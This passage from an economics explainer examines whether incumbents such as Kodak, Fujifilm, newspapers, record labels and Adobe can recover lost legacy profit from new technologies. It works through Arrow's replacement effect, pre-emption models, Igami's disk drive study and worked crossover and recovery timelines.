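Later counts are much less reliable. PetaPixel's figure of 2.1 trillion photographs for 2025 comes from the photography website Photutorial, which estimated 1.9 trillion for 2024. byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* criticizes earlier Photutorial figures, which gave 1.2 trillion for 2021 where one of Photutorial's own sources had 1.12 trillion. Photutorial also estimates that 14.3 trillion photographs exist, while The Dead Pixels Society gives a research firm's estimate of just over 12 trillion saved by 2025. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the growth itself.

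G is a ratio of revenues, so a twentyfold increase in pictures does not make G equal to 20. If only payments for individual pictures count, G is zero, because people no longer pay for each one.

That is too strict, since people pay for the devices that take the pictures. Varian puts worldwide smartphone sales at $400 billion in 2015, ten times the $40 billion that people spent on photographs in 2000. With G at 10 and a new margin one-sixth of the old, a firm that had earned all of that $40 billion and lost it would have needed 60% of the world's smartphone sales to recover its profit. A G of 10 also overstates the market's growth, because a phone replaces more than a dozen other devices, from the alarm clock to the satellite navigator, and only part of its price pays for the camera.

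The cost of the camera parts gives a better idea of how much. Brynjolfsson and four co-authors cite estimates that the cameras in a leading phone of 2017 cost $20 to $35 to make. About 1.5 billion smartphones were sold in 2016, so if all of them had cameras that expensive, the parts would have cost $30 billion to $52 billion. Most phones were cheaper, so G was probably no higher than about 1. A company that supplied every phone camera in the world would have needed profit margins about as high as film's to earn as much as the film business had.

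Some companies have profited from digital photography. Electronics World's *Sony accounts for almost half of global CMOS image sensor revenues* reports that Sony took around 50% of worldwide image sensor revenue in 2025, mainly because of expensive phones. In the year to March 2026, Sony's sensor business made an operating profit of 357 billion yen on sales of 2,152 billion yen, a margin of about 17%. At 150 yen to the dollar, the profit is about $2.4 billion. That is nearly three times what Kodak's film segment earned in 2004, but Sony, unlike Kodak, had no film profit to replace.

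Online services also took some of the money. The amount is hard to measure because many of them store and share pictures for free and make their money from advertising, which also depends on everything else their users do.

Most of the benefit went to the people taking the pictures. In late 2017, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors asked 213 students at a Dutch university how much money they would need to give up their phone's cameras for a month. A few had to go through with it, with tamper-proof tape over the lenses, so the students had reason to answer honestly. The median answer was about €68, more than the cameras had cost to make. Students are not typical of the population, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from €34 to €137. But even at the low end, a year's use of the cameras would be worth several times the price of the parts.

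### How much of an innovation's value its producers keep

Photography is not unusual in this respect. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of their innovations' total value to society, with alternative estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. His data cover US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, considers an innovation that lowers the cost of making a product. The innovator keeps part of the saving as profit and passes the rest on to buyers as a lower price. He estimated that the innovator keeps about 7% in the first year, based on how closely profit margins across the economy followed productivity growth. He assumed that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire, competitors copy the innovation and better products appear.

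For example, if an innovation cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $8, the innovator can at first charge about $8.14 and keep 14 cents. Five years later it keeps about 5 cents, and buyers get the remaining $1.95 of the $2 saving.

The 7% is less certain than the general conclusion. Nordhaus could not estimate the first-year share and the rate of shrinkage together, so he took the 20% from research on how long companies keep renewing their patents. If profits shrink by 40% a year instead, the first-year share is 14% to 21%. But profits that start higher and shrink faster add up to about the same total, and in either case these profits are only about half a percent of output. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

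This is good evidence that a technology can be very useful without being very profitable for the firms that sell it. It is much weaker evidence about any particular incumbent, for three reasons.

1. It is an average, and Nordhaus himself notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farmers have kept little of the gains from rapid productivity growth.
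2. It counts only profit above a normal return on investment. A firm could earn a perfectly good ordinary profit from a new technology and add nothing to the 2.2%.
3. It leaves out the incumbent's legacy profit. A small share of an enormous gain can be a fortune for a firm with little to lose, and far too little for a firm like Kodak.

Applying the 2.2% average to Varian's bounds for the yearly gain from free photographs, $40 billion and $800 billion, gives a wide range, from $0.9 billion to $18 billion. The lower figure is about what Kodak's film segment earned in 2004, and the higher one is about twenty times as much. Neither figure shows which companies would receive the money.

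### Common errors

Shipments can rise while their total value falls, so selling more units doesn't necessarily mean making more profit. Camera shipments peaked in 2010, but according to PetaPixel's *Back Where We Started* (2021), the value of cameras and lenses shipped had peaked in 2008 and fallen by 25% by 2010. Yearly shipments of film cameras had likewise eventually reached 36 million while their total value declined. Value can also grow more slowly than shipments in a recovering market. Canon Rumors' *CIPA* reports that shipments of mirrorless cameras, now the main type with interchangeable lenses, rose by 12.5% in 2025 but their value by only 3.4%, so the average camera brought in about 8% less.

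Treating revenue as profit is a subtler mistake, because both are measured in money. In the late 1990s investors expected rapid innovation to make computer and internet companies extremely profitable, and raised their stock market value by nearly $5.8 trillion in five years. Nordhaus calculated that if these firms kept 7% of the benefits of their faster productivity growth, the extra profits would justify an increase of only about $410 billion. In 2000, at the height of the boom, the computer, electrical equipment and information industries together lost $8 billion, and they lost money in each of the next two years.

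A third error is to ignore sales that the incumbent would have lost anyway, some of them for reasons unrelated to the new technology. Kodak, for instance, already faced Japanese competition in film in the 1980s, and any film sales it would have lost to Fujifilm do not belong in L.

An incumbent also loses sales to rivals' versions of the new product, which matters when it decides whether to sell its own. In the invented example at the start of this section, the incumbent's film profit fell from 60 to 15 after digital cameras arrived. Its own digital camera earned 10, so a manager who blamed that camera for the whole fall of 45 would conclude that it left the firm 35 worse off. But film profit would have fallen to 20 without it, so the camera cost the firm only 5 in film profit and left it 5 better off overall.

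A survey can help separate these losses. The firm can ask buyers of its digital camera what they would have done if that camera had not been on sale. The camera cannibalized film sales to buyers who would have gone on using the firm's film, but it let the firm keep customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's digital camera.

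## Deciding whether the new technology can add to the incumbent's profit

How much an incumbent gains by selling the new product depends mainly on whether rivals can sell it too. Economists have worked on this problem since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist gains as much from an invention as a firm in a competitive industry does.

### The replacement effect

The replacement effect rests on Arrow's analysis of an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. He assumed that the inventor would have the sole right to it forever. A monopolist already makes a good profit with the old method, so it gains only the increase in profit, whereas a competitive firm makes little or no profit beforehand, so nearly everything it earns from the invention is a gain.

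Suppose a film company without rivals earns 60. If it also sold digital cameras, and still had no rivals, it would earn 70, so the cameras would add 10. A newcomer that sold digital cameras in competition with film would gain the full 30 it earned, because it had no profit before. If the cameras cost 20 to develop, the newcomer would develop them if it could. If the film company was sure that nobody else could develop them, it would not do so either, because it would spend 20 to gain 10.

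The comparison is simplest for what Arrow called a drastic invention, one so good that the old technology no longer limits the price its owner can charge. The monopolist and the newcomer would earn the same from it, but the monopolist would gain less overall because it would lose its old profit. With a lesser invention, the newcomer earns less because it must compete with the old technology.

Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention that lowers production costs than an inventor could collect from a competitive industry, because the monopolist charges a higher price and sells fewer units. For example, if an invention saves $1 per unit, its owner can collect up to $100 from a competitive industry that sells 100 units. A monopolist that would sell only 60 units gains less than $60.

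### Pre-emption

Arrow's monopolist could ignore an invention without worrying that someone else would use it, but few real incumbents can. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist and a newcomer competing for the patent on a new technology. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) compares their model to an auction, because the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent.

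If the newcomer gets the patent, the film company earns only 15. The company should therefore compare the 70 it would earn with the patent to 15, not to 60, which makes the patent worth 55 to it. The patent is worth only 30 to the newcomer, so the film company can outbid the newcomer. Adopting an innovation early to keep a rival out is called pre-emption.

The monopolist can outbid the newcomer whenever one firm selling both products would earn more than two competing firms would earn together. Here, one firm would earn 70, while two competing firms would earn a combined 45.

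Of the 55 that digital cameras are worth to the film company, 45 is film profit that it already had and would otherwise lose to an entrant. The other 10 is what a monopolist would gain with no threat of entry. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) makes this distinction.

The company must also spend at least 30 to outbid the newcomer, which leaves it with 40 at most. It keeps its monopoly but is at least 20 worse off than before digital cameras existed.

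According to Gilbert, the result assumes that the highest spender is certain to win, that the patent blocks every route into the new market, that the monopolist has no competition in the old product, and that a newcomer that wins cannot sell its rights to the monopolist.

*Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) shows that without the ban on selling patent rights, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the newcomer could then sell the patent to the film company at any price between 30 and 55, and both would be better off than if they competed. The film company would end up with between 15 and 40, depending on how well it bargained.

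The hope of being bought by an incumbent can also change what newcomers invent. In the model from *The Novelty of Innovation*, newcomers normally try bolder technologies than incumbents do, but they become more cautious if the incumbent may buy them.

In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum replaced the assumption of certainty with a model in which spending more on research only makes success more likely. The film company keeps earning 60 until someone succeeds, so speeding up its own research also ends that profit sooner. If the invention is drastic, the monopolist invests less than the newcomer, as Arrow's reasoning suggests. But Gilbert notes that pre-emption can matter again if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. In some plausible examples, the monopolist then invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

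### When the incumbent cannot keep rivals out

In the third case, a rival will sell digital cameras whatever the film company does. The company earns 15 if it sells only film and 20 if it sells both products. The table compares the three cases before development costs.

| Case | Profit without innovating | Profit after innovating | Gain from innovating | Change from the old profit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
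| Nobody else can sell the new product | 60 | 70 | 10 | +10 |
| Moving first keeps the rival out | 15 | 70 | 55 | +10 |
| The rival enters anyway | 15 | 20 | 5 | −40 |

Managers deciding whether to go ahead need the gain from innovating, while investors comparing the firm with its past need the last column.

A growing market may not help in the third case, because growth attracts more competitors. Suppose each firm must spend 20 to develop a camera, and all camera makers together earn 100 before paying that cost. Five firms can enter, and each just recovers its 20. If the market doubles and margins stay the same, ten firms can enter, and each still just recovers its 20. This simplifies a model that Gilbert describes, in which only the need to recover research costs limits the number of innovating firms.

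An incumbent with the same costs as its competitors would earn nothing from this market after paying for development, however large the market became. If it also lost film profit, the technology would be zero-sum for it. An incumbent that could develop the camera for 12 would keep 8, whether or not the market doubled.

Kodak was in the third case, since rivals could buy or license everything they needed to make a digital camera. If Kodak didn't sell digital cameras, customers could buy them from Canon or Sony, and Kodak would lose their film purchases anyway. Kodak was therefore right to cannibalize film, as long as it could expect to earn something from digital products.

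Even with patent income, Kodak's digital business did not earn enough to replace the film profit it lost. Kodak might have done better to license its inventions and let other companies make the cameras, though its managers could hardly have known this in the 1990s.

### How much cannibalization slowed disk drive makers

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Yale economist Mitsuru Igami measured these effects in the hard disk drive industry, which Christensen had used to develop his theory of disruption. Igami studied drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives.

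An earlier draft, Igami (2013), also titled *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, describes the data, which come from the DISK/TREND Reports, a yearly industry publication that recorded which firms made which drives, along with prices and shipments. The data include 259 yearly records of individual firms for the two sizes. Across all the changes of disk size in the reports, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and they did so about two years later than newcomers.

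Cannibalization could explain the delay, but so could bureaucracy or other problems that make innovation more expensive for an old firm. Pre-emption should have had the opposite effect and made incumbents hurry. Igami separated these influences in three steps:

1. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would replace one size of drive with the other. The more readily they would, the more a firm's new drives would cannibalize its old ones.
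2. He estimated production costs, and from them the profit a firm would make with any given number of competitors.
3. He modelled the firms' decisions each year. A firm that made only old drives could leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive. A newcomer could pay to enter or give up. Igami then looked for the one-off costs that best explained what the firms had actually done.

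Innovating cost between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). A specialized drive maker such as Seagate spent about that much on research and development in a year.

Igami then simulated the industry again, removing one influence at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made old drives and one that could develop new drives without considering the profit on old ones. To remove pre-emption, he had incumbents decide as if their moves would not discourage rivals. In the draft, he also simulated incumbents and newcomers paying the same one-off cost.

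In the published study, cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. The draft's estimate was 51%, so the share depends somewhat on the details of the model. Bureaucracy does not seem to have been the main problem, because innovating cost incumbents substantially less than it cost newcomers. In the draft's simulations, incumbents would have been even slower to innovate without the motive to pre-empt rivals or without their cost advantage.

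The draft also shows that pre-emption works only for a limited time. In its simulation, incumbents became increasingly likely to adopt the new drive until 1988, when demand was about to grow rapidly. Very few adopted it after that, because about a dozen firms were already making the new drives and joining them was no longer profitable.

The 57% is the share of the innovation gap between incumbents and newcomers that Igami's model attributes to cannibalization. It does not measure how much profit incumbents lost. It also does not show that they were wrong to delay, because firms in the model delay only when delaying is more profitable. Igami assumed that firms correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop. Real managers know less, so some of what the model attributes to cannibalization may have been bad forecasting. Still, cannibalization had a large effect in an industry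 whose margins Igami describes as razor-thin. A firm with Kodak's margins on film would have had much more profit to lose.

### Selling both products, and the cost of switching over

Arrow's conclusion applies to cheaper ways of making the same product, but it can fail for new products. If the old and new products can coexist, a monopolist can set both prices together, which a newcomer cannot do. Moresi and Schwartz studied a new product that is cheaper to make but lower in quality than the old one.

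Suppose a monopolist's product costs $4 to make. Fifty customers would pay up to $10 for it and another fifty up to $8. The monopolist charges everyone $8 and makes a $400 profit. It then adds a basic version that costs $2 to make. The first group would pay up to $7.50 for this version and the second up to $7.

The monopolist can now charge $7 for the basic version and raise the price of the original to $9.50. The second group switches to the basic version. The first group has no reason to switch, because either version would leave each of its customers 50 cents better off than buying nothing. Profit rises by $125, with $50 coming from the second group, because the basic version earns $1 more per customer, and $75 from the higher price of the original.

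A newcomer would gain less if competition kept the price of the original at its cost of $4. It would then have to charge $3 or less for the basic version to win the second group, and at $3 it would earn $50.

Moresi and Schwartz find that a monopolist can gain more from a new product than any newcomer could when everyone already buys either the old product or the new one. But when a lower price would still attract new customers, the monopolist in their examples gained less than a newcomer competing with a single seller of the old product. Gilbert adds that the monopolist's advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one obsolete. This advantage would not have helped Kodak, because it could not control the price of digital cameras.

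Incumbents are also less willing to innovate when switching to a new technology disrupts their business. Economists usually assume that it doesn't, but *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) collects evidence that it often does. When General Motors automated its car factories in the 1980s, many of them could make only a small share of their planned output for months. When Japanese steelmakers adopted a better type of furnace in the 1950s and 1960s, their productivity at first fell by 14% and took three years to get back near its old level.

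If adopting the new technology interrupts production, the firm loses the profit on the units it doesn't make, so the interruption costs more when the old product has a high margin. Losing a million units costs $6 million if each earns $6, but $1 million if each earns $1. Holmes and colleagues show that this cost can reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result and strengthen the case against monopoly in Arrow's setting.

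In the film example, suppose that switching over costs the incumbent 15 in lost film profit. Its gain from innovating falls from 10 to −5 if nobody threatens it and from 5 to −10 if the rival enters anyway, so it should not innovate in either case. If it can keep the rival out, its gain falls from 55 to 40, which is still more than the newcomer's 30. The newcomer would outbid it if switching over cost more than 25.

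This argument applies when a firm must convert the factory or organization that earns its current profit. Kodak could develop digital cameras in a separate division while its film factories kept running, so the argument explains little of what happened to Kodak.

### Five questions about an incumbent

Whether a technology can add to an incumbent's profit depends on the answers to five questions.

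| Question | Evidence needed | Kodak and digital cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new product a substitute or a complement? | What customers spend on the old product before and after they adopt the new one | A substitute for film |
| Does it still use the incumbent's input? | How much of the incumbent's product goes into each unit of the new one, and the profit on it | No film, and paper only if the customer wanted prints |
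| Can the incumbent prevent entry? | The number of sellers, where they get their parts, and whether prices are falling towards cost | No |
| Do the firm's skills carry over? | Its costs, quality and margins in the new product, compared with those of newcomers | Research on sensors did, but the ability to coat film did not |
| Do old and new compete for the same scarce capacity? | Whether plants and staff are fully occupied, and what each product earns from them | Not for factories, but they did compete for cash |

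**Is the new product a substitute or a complement?** Sales of both products can rise together because the economy is growing or both are getting cheaper. A better test is to follow the same adopters over time and compare them with similar customers who have not adopted the new product. Comparing adopters with everyone else can mislead, because keen photographers may both buy more film than other people and be the first to buy a digital camera.

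The answer can also change, as it did for digital photography and home printing once people could show their pictures on a phone. UCLA Anderson Review describes a similar risk for carmakers, based on research by Ron Adner and Marvin Lieberman. Technologies that make a car safer, easier to use and better connected are complements at first, but they can gradually make the carmaker less important.

**Does the new product still use the incumbent's input?** A firm can lose a product to a new technology and still profit by supplying a part for the replacement. Sony, for example, supplies image sensors for the phones that replaced compact cameras. The firm can estimate this profit by multiplying the number of new products sold by the amount of its input in each and by the profit per unit of input. If the old product used two of the firm's parts and the new one uses one, at the same profit per part,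 the new product must sell twice as many units to replace the lost profit.

**Can the incumbent prevent entry?** Owning a patent is not enough to prevent entry. In 1983 the Scottish firm Rodime became the first to make 3.5-inch disk drives in volume, and in 1986 it obtained a patent on the idea of a drive that size. It sued its competitors, and several, including IBM and Fujitsu, eventually paid for licences but kept making drives. Rodime announced in 1991 that it would stop manufacturing, and a US appeals court rejected its claims in 1995 and 1996. Like Kodak, it had earned money from its patents without keeping competitors out.

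In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) distinguishes whether customers would move to a firm that offered them something better from whether rivals can quickly copy an innovation. Brand loyalty or the trouble of switching can keep customers from moving, which may protect an incumbent that has no useful patents. If rivals can quickly copy the innovation, even the firm that wins the customers earns little from them.

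The absence of rivals today is weak evidence that none will come. In the *Disruptive Timing* model, a newcomer chooses when to enter and can time its entry to delay or deter the incumbent's response.

**Do the firm's skills carry over?** In some cases an incumbent has no realistic way to respond. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, surveyed experts on 77 cases that Christensen had interpreted as examples of his theory. A follow-up article on EIX, a website about entrepreneurship, reported that in almost 40% of the cases the incumbents lacked the capabilities to meet the new threat. Postal services, for instance, had little to help them compete with email. In almost 40% of the cases, no disruptive newcomer displaced the incumbents. These judgements were made with hindsight, but they suggest that neither failure nor survival is the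 normal outcome.

Skills add to profit only if competitors lack them. The disk drive makers had an advantage because they could add the new drive more cheaply than newcomers could. Market share is a poor test of such an advantage because a firm can gain share by charging low prices. Kodak led in digital cameras without making a profit on them. A better sign is a margin that stays above those of competitors selling the same kind of product.

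**Do the old and new products compete for the same scarce capacity?** Even if customers want both products, a firm may be unable to make enough of both. Suppose a machine earns $6 an hour making the old product and $4 an hour making the new one. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, making the new product adds $4 an hour. If the machine is already fully occupied with the old product, switching it to the new one reduces earnings by $2 an hour.

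Kodak's film factories had spare capacity as demand fell, so making cameras did not reduce the amount of film it could make, and the scarce resource was cash. A firm whose factories are full needs to compare products by profit per hour of machine time rather than per unit. Suppose an old product earns $6 a unit and a new one earns $4, but the firm can make two of the new product in the time it takes to make one of the old. The new product is then more profitable, because it earns $8 in the time the old one earns $6.

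## Estimating how long new profit takes to replace the old

Even if a new business will eventually earn as much as the old one, the firm may run out of cash first. Companies often announce that a new business has "overtaken" the old one, but the word can refer to several events, some of which happen while total profit is still falling.

### Four dates

| Date | What happens | Kodak's film and consumer digital businesses |
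|---|---|---|
| Break-even | The new business stops losing money | 2003 by the usual account, 2006 for the consumer segment |
| New revenue passes old revenue | Customers spend more on the firm's new product than on its old one | By 2008 |
| Crossover date | New profit first exceeds what remains of the legacy profit | 2010 |
| Recovery date | New and legacy profit together regain the former peak | Never |

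A business that breaks even has not yet replaced any of the old profit. Revenue is a poor guide too when margins differ.

When Kodak passed its crossover date in 2010, consumer digital and film together earned only $395 million, compared with the photography division's operating income of $1.4 billion in 2000, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived*. Kodak drew the boundaries of its divisions differently in 2000, but that cannot explain a billion-dollar gap. The crossover also reversed in 2011, when film earned $34 million and the digital business lost $349 million.

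### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a legacy profit of 60 that falls by 25% a year. Its new business has revenue of 20 and a margin of 10%, so it earns 2, and it grows by 40% a year. After t years:

- legacy profit = 60 × 0.75^t
- new profit = 2 × 1.4^t

| Year | Legacy profit | New profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| 4 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 25 |
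| 6 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| 7 | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| 8 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 3 | 58 | 61 |

At the start, legacy profit is 30 times new profit. Each year that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.4 / 0.75, or about 1.87. The crossover comes when the ratio reaches 1:

**t = ln(30) / ln(1.4 / 0.75) ≈ 5.4 years**

Total profit is then about 25, close to its lowest point. The recovery date has no equally simple formula, but a spreadsheet shows that total profit returns to 60 after about ten years.

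Over the nine years between, the firm earns about 236 less than if it had kept making 60 a year, a loss of almost four years of its original profit. It stays profitable throughout this example, but it may have pensions, interest and dividends to pay that it could only afford with a profit of 60.

New revenue passes old revenue much earlier than new profit replaces the old. If the legacy profit of 60 came from revenue of 100, and both fall at the same rate, new revenue exceeds old revenue after about two and a half years. The new business then earns only one-sixth as much profit as the old one.

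The recovery also depends on the new business growing for a long time. If it stops growing after year 7, its profit stays at 21 while the legacy profit keeps shrinking. Total profit never gets above 29, so the recovery never happens.

Doubling the new margin to 20% changes the dates as follows:

| | New margin 10% | New margin 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover date | 5.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Total profit at crossover | 25 | 34 |
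| Recovery date | 10 years | 7.7 years |
| Highest later total if growth stops after year 7 | 29 | 50 |

A business growing 40% a year doubles in about two years, so doubling its margin brings the recovery forward by about two years. But even with the higher margin, a firm does not recover if its new business stops growing after year 7.

### Why an early crossover can be bad news

New profit can overtake legacy profit because the new business is growing or because the old one is collapsing. In the next table, the new business still has a 10% margin and 40% growth, and only the rate at which legacy profit falls changes.

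| Yearly fall in legacy profit | Crossover date | Total profit at crossover | Recovery date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 years | 53 | 8.6 years |
| 25% | 5.4 years | 25 | 9.9 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 12 | 10.1 years |

The firm with the fastest collapse reaches the crossover first and recovers last. An executive who promised investors an early crossover could keep the promise by letting the old business fail. In the last row, total profit is still falling at the crossover.

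The recovery date depends mainly on the new business. With no legacy profit left, the new business would need about 10.1 years to earn 60. If it grew by 30% a year instead of 40%, recovery would take about 13 years, and at 20% it would take 18 to 19 years.

An analyst should also check whether the market is large enough for the forecast. At a 10% margin, new profit can grow from 2 to 58 in ten years only if revenue grows from 20 to almost 580. If the film business had revenue of 100, the firm is assuming it can build a business nearly six times as large.

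### Fujifilm after 2000

Fujifilm is the usual counterexample to Kodak. When world demand for film peaked in 2000, photographic materials made up about 60% of Fujifilm's sales and two-thirds of its profit, according to The Shashi's *Fujifilm Holdings*, a company history. By 2010, world demand for film had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

Fujifilm was not especially quick to respond. In the late 1990s it was competing for first or second place in digital cameras worldwide, but cameras looked unattractive inside a company that made so much money from film. Shigetaka Komori became president in 2000, but Minoru Onishi, president until 1996, remained a powerful chairman. The Shashi dates the change of strategy to 2003, when Komori became chief executive.

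Komori's 2004 plan, VISION75, combined cuts in the photography business with investment elsewhere. Fujifilm cut about 5,000 jobs but kept spending around ¥200 billion a year on research. It also made an inventory of its technologies and compared them with what growing markets needed. PetaPixel reports that the inventory took a year and a half.

The best match was in liquid-crystal displays (LCDs), which need a thin protective film that Fujifilm could make with its photographic know-how. Komori ordered four production lines when his managers wanted to start with one, although he did not know whether LCDs would beat plasma screens, which did not need the film. Fujifilm later supplied 70% of the market.

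Fujifilm could afford such bets because it had saved for decades. Nojiri (2017), in *富士フイルムの事業転換と成功の背景*, found that its ratio of cash to sales was on average more than three times that of other Japanese fine-chemical makers, and cites an estimate that it spent ¥700 billion on acquisitions after 2000. Fujifilm had also diversified long before it needed to, setting up Fuji Xerox, a copier joint venture, in 1962 and selling display films from the early 1990s.

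Nojiri excluded Fuji Xerox from the accounts to see how the rest of Fujifilm had done. The imaging division, which sold digital cameras as well as film, made operating losses for about ten years from 2003. Any profit from Fujifilm's other businesses was therefore larger than imaging's, so they passed their crossover date by 2003 at the latest.

The recovery date is harder to determine. Fujifilm's management wrote in its *Sustainability Report 2007* (2007) that it believed it had built a business that would provide stable profits. Operating income then rose by 83.4% to ¥207.3 billion in the year to March 2008. World of Print's *Fujifilm Jahresabschluß* (2008) attributes this increase to the restructuring of the two previous years.

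The profits were not stable. Large Format Review's *Fujifilm report 2nd Quarter results* shows that in one quarter of the slump that followed, operating income before restructuring charges fell 84.1% to ¥7.6 billion, and Fujifilm made a loss after those charges. Its operating loss for the full year to March 2010 was about ¥42 billion.

Film was only part of the cause. When management cut its forecast for the year to March 2009, it blamed the world economy and raw material prices, World of Print reported. Konica Minolta had decided in 2006 to leave the camera and film business, yet its operating income still fell by 63%, from ¥119.6 billion in the year to March 2008 to ¥44.0 billion in the year to March 2010, according to its *Annual Report 2010*. A recession can therefore delay a recovery date by years, so a late recovery may be weak evidence about the new business.

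Fujifilm's profit before tax was ¥199.3 billion in the year to March 2008. Ten years later it was still slightly lower, at ¥197.8 billion, according to the company's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2018). *有価証券報告書* (2019) gives ¥212.8 billion for the following year, and PrintWeek's *Fujifilm pre-tax profit reaches record high* confirms that this was a record. Japanese consumer prices rose by less than 5% over those eleven years, so profit slightly exceeded its 2008 level even after inflation.

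By that measure, Fujifilm regained its former peak for good about 18 years after film demand peaked. Cost cuts from structural reforms added ¥31 billion to profit in the record year. Without them, profit would have stayed below its 2008 level.

Profit relative to the money invested took even longer to recover. Nojiri calculates that Fujifilm's return on assets averaged 8.6% from 1989 to 2000 and 5.1% from 2001 to 2015. He concludes that the new businesses were not yet as profitable as film had been. A more enthusiastic PetaPixel article reports that Fujifilm's revenue grew by 57% in the ten years to 2010, while Kodak's fell by 48%. But much of Fujifilm's growth came from Fuji Xerox, which it already partly owned. Fujifilm began including all of Fuji Xerox's sales in its accounts in 2001, after raising its stake.

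Fujifilm's profit before tax has since grown, from ¥235.9 billion in the year to March 2021 to ¥340.6 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its *有価証券報告書* (2025). Fujifilm (2026) reported record operating income of ¥350.2 billion for the year to March 2026. Part of the recent growth in yen reflects exchange rates, which Fujifilm (2026) gave as one reason for raising its revenue forecast in August.

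Photography has become a large source of profit for Fujifilm again. In the quarter to September 2026, imaging earned ¥50.1 billion on revenue of ¥162.3 billion, a margin of 30.9%, according to *Fujifilm imaging revenue rises 11% as instax drives second-quarter growth* (Pageau, 2026). With the ¥43.4 billion from the quarter before, its half-year profit was ¥93.5 billion. That equalled about two-thirds of the whole company's ¥141.2 billion profit, the same share that photographic materials had in 2000.

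Much of this comes from Instax, a range of instant cameras whose owners must keep buying film. Fujifilm has thus kept a small, high-margin version of the business that digital cameras destroyed, with little competition from phones.

The two-thirds share is partly a result of losses in other divisions. Healthcare lost ¥12.7 billion in the quarter to June, and the division that sells office equipment and services lost ¥17.0 billion. In the first three months of 2026, each of Fujifilm's four divisions made a profit of between ¥24.5 billion and ¥30.7 billion.

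The healthcare loss also shows how long a replacement can take. Fujifilm began making biological drugs for other firms in 2011, when it bought two manufacturers from Merck (*Integrated Report 2025*, 2025). Fifteen years later, Fujifilm blamed the loss mainly on that business's rising costs and on the price of silver.

### US newspapers

American newspapers took in $49.4 billion from advertising in 2005, including $2.0 billion from their websites, according to their trade association. By 2012, print advertising had fallen from $47.4 billion to $18.9 billion, while digital advertising had grown to $3.4 billion. The papers gained about five cents of digital revenue for each dollar of print revenue they lost.

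The Pew Research Center put U.S. newspaper advertising revenue at $9.8 billion in 2022, with 48% of it digital. Digital revenue had almost caught up with print, but it was less than a tenth of what print had earned in 2005. Total advertising revenue was 80% lower than in 2005, or 87% lower after inflation. Revenue from readers was about $11 billion in both years, which meant it lost a third of its purchasing power.

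These figures are revenue, but they set an upper limit on profit. Listed newspaper companies commonly had operating margins of around 20% in the early 2000s. If the whole industry had similar margins, its operating profit was roughly $12 billion a year. Digital advertising brought in less than $5 billion in 2022, so it could not have replaced that profit even if it had cost nothing to sell.

Newspapers could charge advertisers high prices because a shop or an employer had few other ways to reach everyone in a city. Newspaper websites had plenty of readers, but advertisers could now reach those readers through Google, Facebook or the free listings on Craigslist. *The New York Times* has built a profitable business on digital subscriptions, but it sells to readers around the world, which a local paper can hardly do.

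### Recorded music

US record companies had $14.6 billion in revenue in 1999, mostly from CDs, according to their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America. File sharing then let people copy music for free. Paid downloads, the companies' first digital product, never brought in much more than $3 billion a year, partly because customers could buy one song instead of an album. Total revenue fell below $7 billion in the mid-2010s.

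Subscriptions to streaming services such as Spotify reversed the decline. Revenue reached $15.0 billion in 2021, 83% of it from streaming, and passed its 1999 peak of $14.6 billion after 22 years. But that peak was worth about $24 billion in 2021 prices. Adjusted for inflation, revenue was still more than a third below its peak in both 2021 and 2024.

The RIAA's figures show what customers paid, and record companies share that money with shops or streaming services. The record companies' profit may have recovered sooner than revenue, since streaming saves them the cost of making and shipping CDs and taking back unsold ones.

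Unlike newspapers, the record companies owned rights that the new sellers needed. Anyone could write a program to play songs, but a legal service had to license the songs from the companies that held the rights. Once people were willing to pay for streaming, much of the money therefore went to the incumbents, although the rights had not protected them from piracy or a long slump.

### Adobe's change to subscriptions

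Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design software, used to sell its programs for a single payment. It started to offer them by subscription in 2012 and announced in 2013 that it would stop developing new versions for outright sale. Its annual reports show the effect:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.40 billion | $1.18 billion |
| 2013 | $4.06 billion | $0.42 billion |
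| 2014 | $4.15 billion | $0.41 billion |
| 2015 | $4.80 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 2016 | $5.85 billion | $1.49 billion |

Subscription revenue passed revenue from outright sales in 2014, the year with the lowest profit. Operating profit passed its 2012 level in 2016. US prices rose by about 4.5% between 2012 and 2016, so inflation makes little difference to this comparison.

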